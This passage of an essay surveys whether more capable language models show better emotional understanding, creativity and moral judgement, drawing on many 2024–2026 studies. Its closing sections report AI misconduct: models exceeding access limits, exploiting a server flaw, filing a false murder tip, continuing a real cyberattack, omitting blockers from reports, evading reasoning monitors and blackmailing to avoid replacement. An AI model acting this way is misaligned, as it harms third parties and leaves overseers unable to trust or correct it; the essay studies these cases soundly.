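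The ratings depend heavily on the judge's preferences. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine language models being tested. It ranked its own replies third in Chinese and seventh in English, so it does not seem to have favoured them. Lv and colleagues compared several possible judges with three psychologists, and GPT-5 agreed with the psychologists slightly more often overall than Gemini did. They chose Gemini because its agreement was more consistent and it was better at marking down replies that were correct but formulaic. They also penalised long replies. Each decision is defensible, but together they lower the scores of models that answer distress with a long list of suggestions, which some users may want.

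The ratings reflect how large the judge thought each win was as well as who won, so a gap in ratings doesn't translate directly into a win rate. In Chinese, GPT-5 was rated 427 points below Doubao but still won 35 per cent of their comparisons, excluding draws.

GPT-5's results were uneven within conversation too. In English it ranked second of the nine models at helping people cope with their feelings and last at sounding natural. It had the ability to help, and it might well have written shorter and warmer replies if asked. FACET's conversations therefore seem to measure mainly the style a model tends to use because of its training, which a company can change without improving the model's reasoning. Newer models have replaced all nine, so the rankings are out of date, but a gap between identifying what someone feels and responding well could recur in any model.

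### Are models' ideas original?

Some studies of divergent thinking find that people do better than models, and others find the reverse. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) lists examples of both and attributes the conflict mainly to differences in method. It also objects to treating "humans" as a single group, and separates more creative people from less creative ones. This distinction matters because a model could easily do better than the average person but worse than a good novelist.

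Many of these studies use the Divergent Association Task, which involves naming ten words that are as different from one another as possible. The score is the average distance in meaning between pairs of words, which a computer program estimates from how people use the words in text. "Cat, dog, rabbit" would score low, while "cat, algebra, vinegar" would score high.

The task is quick and needs no judges, but it is a doubtful measure of a machine's creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that it mainly captures novelty, which is only half of the usual definition. The study examines how much a score means by comparing models with a program that picks random words from a dictionary and another designed to score high. The comparison with random words is useful because they can be far apart in meaning without any creative thought behind them. A high score may indicate that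 a person can escape obvious associations, but a model might reach the same score by taking one word from each of ten unrelated fields.

*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) examines whether several semantic distance tests predict how creative models are in other tasks. Its subtitle mentions evidence for "jagged creativity", which suggests that a model can be inventive at one task and ordinary at another. People's creativity is also uneven, but psychologists have had decades to check which tests are predictive for people, and those checks do not carry over to machines.

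A model's ideas may be too alike even if each one is original. If 100 people each suggest a use for a rope that hardly anyone else would think of, together they might supply 100 new ideas. If a model suggests the same unusual use to 100 users, each answer would score well for originality against a list of human answers, but the users would have only one new idea between them.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) reports that language models' answers are more alike than people's, both in listing uses for a rope and in the ten-word task. The instructions for the rope task may exaggerate the effect, since they ask for "feasible" uses of one to five words each, which leaves little room for unusual answers. The wording of instructions also affects how original people's answers are.

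The emotional tests offer some independent evidence of sameness in what language models write. In the second part of their study, Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the five tests, 105 scenarios in all. Human raters found 88 per cent of these not very similar to any original scenario, and people found the new tests about as hard as the old ones on average. But when 457 people sorted the scenarios into piles by content, they made slightly fewer piles for ChatGPT's scenarios (6.4 on average) than for the originals (6.9). In one test of only 18 scenarios, ChatGPT included both a woman who is nervous about a presentation and a woman who fears public speaking. The difference in the number of piles is small, and ChatGPT-4 is an old model, but this was a practical writing task rather than a laboratory game.

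Different companies' models may also resemble one another. The six models that took the emotional tests gave closely matching answers, with an agreement score of .88 out of 1. Such agreement is desirable when a question has a right answer, but less so if millions of people ask the same few models for the plot of a story, because they might get similar plots.

There is little direct evidence on whether a model's capabilities score predicts its creativity. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* cites work showing that models' divergent thinking has improved over time. Capabilities scores have risen over the same years, so the two measures would correlate across old and new models even if they had improved for unrelated reasons. A better test would compare models released around the same time.

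### Mathematics as creative achievement

Psychologists put more trust in patents and publications than in lists of uses for a brick, and by that standard the evidence from 2026 is much stronger. In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

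When a globe spins, the line through its poles stays in place. Every linear transformation of three-dimensional space, meaning any combination of operations such as turning, stretching and flattening, maps some line or plane into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether something similar is always true in Hilbert space, a version of ordinary space with infinitely many dimensions. Claude proved that it isn't by constructing a counterexample. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

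In November, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster method of finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network, another problem that had been open for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers checked, simplified and explained the result.

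Both results are new, and they are useful to mathematicians because they answer questions that many able people had failed to answer. They therefore meet the definition of creativity that psychologists apply to people. That definition concerns the product, however it was reached, so the results qualify even if, as a sceptic may say, the models only searched through a huge number of possibilities. Human mathematicians also try many ideas that fail.

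A language model can suggest rather similar uses for a rope and still solve a famous problem, because brainstorming requires many different ideas while a proof requires only one that works. Mathematicians, and sometimes computers, can check a proof, so a model can fail repeatedly with little harm and people will remember the success. Developers can also train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but there is no such check for whether a poem is good. The proofs are strong evidence of creative achievement in mathematics but provide almost no evidence about fiction or music. Human creativity shows a milder version of this pattern, since intelligence predicts achievement better in science than in the arts.

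### Choosing which ideas to pursue

Research also takes what scientists often call taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth the effort. Two recent tests of taste in AI research had very different results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent carried out the work, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so this kind of judgement is improving rapidly along with other abilities.

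*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

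The apparent decline may be partly luck. Random guessing on 92 pairs would match the experts at least 60 per cent of the time in about one attempt in 25, so the earlier model's score is not strong evidence that it did better than guessing. Still, the newer models were much more capable in general, and there is no evidence that this helped them match the experts.

The most likely reason for the contrast is that TasteVal gives models feedback. A model runs an experiment, sees what happens, adjusts its plan and is scored on the results. In TASTE, it has to predict which of two proposals experts would prefer without trying either. The experts may sometimes be wrong, but the estimate of 77 per cent for people suggests that they share a standard that models have not yet learned.

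### Which skills rise together

Among language models that differ greatly in general ability, the more able ones clearly do better on written tests of emotional understanding. Of the 11 models that Williams and Rosman tested, the weakest three scored 15 to 24 per cent on the test of understanding emotions, and the strongest three scored 71 to 80 per cent. The models' scores on that test correlate at about .95 with those on the stories about lies and misunderstandings. Two tests of this kind would not correlate so closely in people. The weakest models could barely follow the text, which would have lowered their scores on any written test.

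Among strong models, these skills are less consistently correlated. In the FACET results, models that were better at recognising openly expressed emotions were also better at judging the seriousness of a crisis, with correlations of about .8 in both Chinese and English. But the correlation between recognising emotions and choosing a socially suitable response was about −.3 in Chinese and zero in English. Most of the models had similar scores for suitable responses, so chance could easily have hidden a real relationship. Still, the results resemble what process overlap theory would predict, which is that a basic weakness limits every skill at once, and the skills become less correlated when that weakness is gone.

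A high capabilities score is therefore good evidence that a model will answer written questions about emotions well and do well at research where it can test its ideas. It is much weaker evidence about how the model will speak to someone who is upset, whether it can read facial expressions, or how varied its ideas will be. Training could improve all of these, but developers would have to aim for them separately, as they already do when they choose how a model should sound.

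## Moral knowledge and moral conduct in language models

More capable language models know more about morality than weaker ones, but it is much less clear that they behave better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *Safetywashing*, using models that are now several generations old.

### Moral tests and the capabilities score

Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge.
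2. They used the first component of these results, which accounted for 71 per cent of the variance, to give each model a capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score, and again by their results on each safety test with the safest model at the top. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

Three of the tests concern morality. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises ordinary moral norms in everyday situations. In MACHIAVELLI, a model plays text adventure games in which it can seek power or harm other characters. The sycophancy test measures how often a model repeats the answer the user prefers.

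| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | .82 | .82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does little harm in the games | −.50 | −.32 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −.67 | −.67 |

The more capable model knew more about ethics in about four out of five pairs of models, but it was also more sycophantic in about three out of four pairs.

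The correlation for ETHICS is much higher than the .30 to .50 that Kohlberg estimated between intelligence and moral reasoning in people. One likely reason is that the models varied widely in size, as they did in Ilić and Gignac's comparison. The smallest had half a billion parameters.

The result for the games needs more caution. With only 26 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.74 to −.14. Ren and colleagues also note that scores in the games varied little between models. A correlation shows how consistently two rankings agree, not how large the differences are, so the more capable models may have behaved only slightly worse.

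The sycophancy result is stronger, and it was almost the same (−.66) among base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. Rewarding models for pleasing users therefore can't be the whole cause. Perhaps a weak model often can't work out which answer the user prefers, and so can't repeat it. If so, its low sycophancy is due to a lack of skill, and we can infer little from it about how the model would behave if it were more capable.

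Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability, while tests of how models are inclined to behave may not, though they warn against assuming this about any test without checking. They also consider several arguments dubious, including the argument that since intelligent people tend to be more cooperative, AI will naturally become more ethical as it becomes smarter. Their results did not support that argument.

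"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked models' capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report higher scores on these benchmarks and present this as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

### Are larger models closer to human judgement?

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested newer models with dilemmas based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. Takemoto gave 75 model configurations thousands of such dilemmas, which varied in nine factors, including the age, sex, fitness and social status of the possible victims, whether they were people or pets, and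 whether they were crossing legally.

For each of nine factors, Takemoto compared how much it changed the model's chance of sparing someone with how much it changed people's. For example, if people are 50 percentage points more likely to spare a group when it is young rather than elderly, but a model is only 20 points more likely, the gap is .30. If the gap for sparing people over pets is .40 and the other seven gaps are zero, the model's distance from human judgement is √(.30² + .40²), or .50. A distance of zero would mean that every factor influenced the model exactly as much as it influenced people on average.

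Larger models were closer to people, and the relationship followed a power law:

distance ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.10

Multiplying a model's parameters by ten multiplies its expected distance by 10^−0.10, or about .79. The model in the example would go from .50 to about .40 with ten times as many parameters, and to about .32 with a hundred times as many. Halving the distance would take a model roughly 1,000 times larger, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Size accounted for only half of the variance, so models of the same size could differ considerably. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among the smaller models.

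A larger model might do better here partly because it answers more consistently. If a model chose at random, no factor would affect its choices, and it would spare young and elderly people equally often. Its answers would then differ from people's even if it had no unusual moral views. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that earlier models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Takemoto gave every model the same prompts, so the study doesn't show how much its results depend on the wording.

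Agreement with the average person is also a doubtful standard of morality. If people are more willing to sacrifice someone of low social status, a model has to reproduce that preference to get a perfect score.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, seems to have found the opposite of Takemoto's result. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared the ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. In one description, a teenager laughs at an amputee on the subway, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

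Most models judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on freedom more harshly than the American raters did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less harshly. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models gave ratings further from the human ones than the smaller models did.

The two findings can both be true, because a model might agree with people about whom a car should spare and disagree with them about how wrong it is to break a curfew. The human samples also differ, since Kirgis used only American responses from a survey published in 2015. Kirgis had two to six models from each company and judged the trend from their positions on a plot, so that trend is less certain than the one Takemoto found.

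The direction of the change matches research on people, in which higher intelligence went with putting kindness above tradition. Models may have absorbed similar values from educated people's writing, or companies may have trained them to avoid cruel and unfair answers. Kirgis could not tell which stage of training was responsible. One possible explanation, Kirgis suggests, is that companies train models to value honesty, which often conflicts with loyalty. For instance, an honest employee may have to report a colleague.

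### Mature reasons and other choices

Models also give much more sophisticated moral reasons than most people do. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma. They then used another language model to assign each answer to one of Kohlberg's stages of moral development.

| Stage | Models' answers | Typical for people |
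|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (punishment, self-interest, approval) | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 (law and social order) | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 and 6 (principles) | 86% | about 20% |

Capability made little difference to stage scores. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17, and none of the 13 models averaged below 5. Size accounted for about 5 per cent of the variance.

Most models gave reasons that fitted their choices fairly well. Some, however, gave reasons typical of Stages 5 and 6 but made choices that seemed to belong to Stage 3 or 4. For example, a model might write that a life always matters more than property, then conclude that Heinz should obey the law. The mismatch was largest in three medium-sized models and smallest in two large ones trained for reasoning. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned how mature moral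 reasoning sounds but not how to do it.

This is plausible, but the evidence has weaknesses. Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their decisions, so assigning one to a model's choice is questionable. Kasat and colleagues also think it suspicious that models reasoned at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, but a thoughtful person might appeal to principles in all six as well. No people checked the scores, and the models that gave them had themselves been trained to favour talk of rights and dignity, so they may have scored such answers too high.

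The choices were also only written answers. A mismatch between a reason and a recommendation is a fault in reasoning, unlike the more familiar human failing of not following one's own good advice.

### How to tell moral competence from imitation

If a model can produce mature reasons by imitation, a test has to measure something else. In *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable). A student who has memorised the answers to an ethics exam shows only moral performance.

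UAB Reporter (2026) describes the tests proposed in a paper that the philosopher Joshua May worked on, with comments from him. Models' training data probably includes every well-known dilemma and what philosophers have written about it, so researchers need to invent new ones. In the new dilemmas, the answer that sounds right should be wrong. One example in the paper concerns the odd family relationships that artificial insemination can create.

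Researchers should also ask each question in several forms, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a short reply instead of a choice from a list. Researchers should then change one detail at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, so a competent model should change its answer when that detail is added. It should keep its answer when the new detail is irrelevant, such as the day of the week on which the lie is told.

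Early results from tests of this kind conflict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that several models did worse than people when the morally relevant facts were hidden among irrelevant ones. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reported more encouraging results. When irrelevant material was added to cases, the eight models tested listed a different number of moral considerations, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

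The method of questioning may explain some of the disagreement. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that researchers underestimate models by asking open questions that don't prompt the models to set out everything relevant. When leading models instead wrote marking guides for analyses of moral cases, their guides covered 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in guides written by people. This is good evidence that models know what matters in a case, but weaker evidence that they would pick it out unprompted, which is often the harder part in real life.

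Haas and colleagues also point out that moral norms differ between cultures, so a single answer key is inadequate for a system used worldwide. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe how one model can answer from several incompatible moral points of view. A good answer may therefore show only which point of view the question happened to evoke.

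May doesn't think current models are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Even passing all these tests would show only that a model judges well, not that it would act well, since a skilled swindler may also have good moral judgment.

### What models do when they act

Models now browse websites, run programs and send messages, so their developers can observe their conduct as well as their answers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of misconduct by the company's Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government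 agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip through a form on a page about an unsolved murder while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it might have information and had seen someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

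If asked, most language models would probably say that inventing evidence in a murder case is wrong. Claude may have treated the page as an exercise and never considered that real detectives might read the tip. Rest thought that people have to notice a moral issue before their reasoning can help, and a model could also fail to notice one.

That explanation doesn't fit every case. In September, Anthropic reported a case in which it had instructed Claude Mythos 5 to carry out a cyberattack exercise. After researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the target was real, the model acknowledged that it was more likely to do real harm but continued to attack. Anthropic adds that its models did not try to hide what they had done in these incidents and sometimes tried to stop the task.

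Incidents like these show that models can behave badly. Judging whether more capable models do so more often would also require knowing how many opportunities each model had. Developers' tests are more useful for this comparison because they put successive models in the same situations.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, compares the new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention that something had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The new models were more capable overall, so capability evidently did not improve every kind of conduct.

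*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two further findings from OpenAI's technical report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make good results harder to interpret, because a model that can detect tests or evade monitors may behave well only when it is being observed, or may only appear to behave well.

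### Training or capability?

Myers and Everett attribute capable models' agreement with human morality largely to safety work. Anthropic's tests for blackmail seem to support this view. The Jerusalem Post reports that in 2025, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or other misconduct in up to 96 per cent of tests in a simulated company. It was most likely to do so when it faced replacement or its goals conflicted. Anthropic says its newer, much more capable models no longer do this. The company believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

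If a model learned to blackmail from text, developers can presumably train it not to. But the newer models differ from Claude Opus 4 in training and capability, and they may also recognise such a well-known test. Training that stops one kind of misconduct also doesn't necessarily stop others. Case studies from the summer of 2026 on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe several other kinds, including altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript.

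Comparing released models can be misleading, because companies usually put the most safety work into their most capable models. The invented numbers below show how often four models might misbehave in a test.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Without training for good behaviour | 20% | 40% |
| With training for good behaviour | 10% | 15% |

The large model behaves worse than the small one both with and without this training, but it also benefits more from the training. Capability here therefore makes misconduct both more likely and easier to correct. If a company releases the small model without the training and the large one with it, the public will see misconduct fall from 20 to 15 per cent and may wrongly conclude that greater capability improves behaviour.

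Some existing results come closer to separating the two influences. In Ren and colleagues' base models, which had not been trained as assistants, sycophancy still increased with capability. This result fits the top row of the invented table, at least for one kind of behaviour in old models.

Takemoto found that, after accounting for size, newer models were no closer to human judgement than older ones. Better training methods should have produced some improvement over time, so this result seems to give some support to size as the explanation. That support is limited because 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for training to change. Nearly all the models had also had some training as assistants, so the study could not show what effect size would have without it.

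Kasat and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of training by looking at a model built for programming, which had probably received less moral training than general assistants. They expected it to reason at a lower stage and say that it did, but their figures don't support this. The programming model averaged 5.33, higher than six of the other 12 models, including a general model of similar size from the same family, which averaged 5.00. It did use a narrower moral vocabulary, so training may affect how models talk about morality more than it affects the stage of their reasoning.

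OpenAI's results include a much cleaner comparison. When the company added instructions to Codex, its programming tool, the new models failed to mention obstacles much less often. The instructions didn't make the models more capable, since the models could already report a missing file but often didn't until told to.

A proper experiment would start with base models of several sizes and give copies of each different amounts of training for good behaviour. Researchers could then see how capability affects conduct without such training, how the training changes conduct at each size, and whether larger models respond to it better. They would need to test the models in unfamiliar situations that the models could not distinguish from ordinary work, since a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would otherwise look the same as one that behaves well in general.
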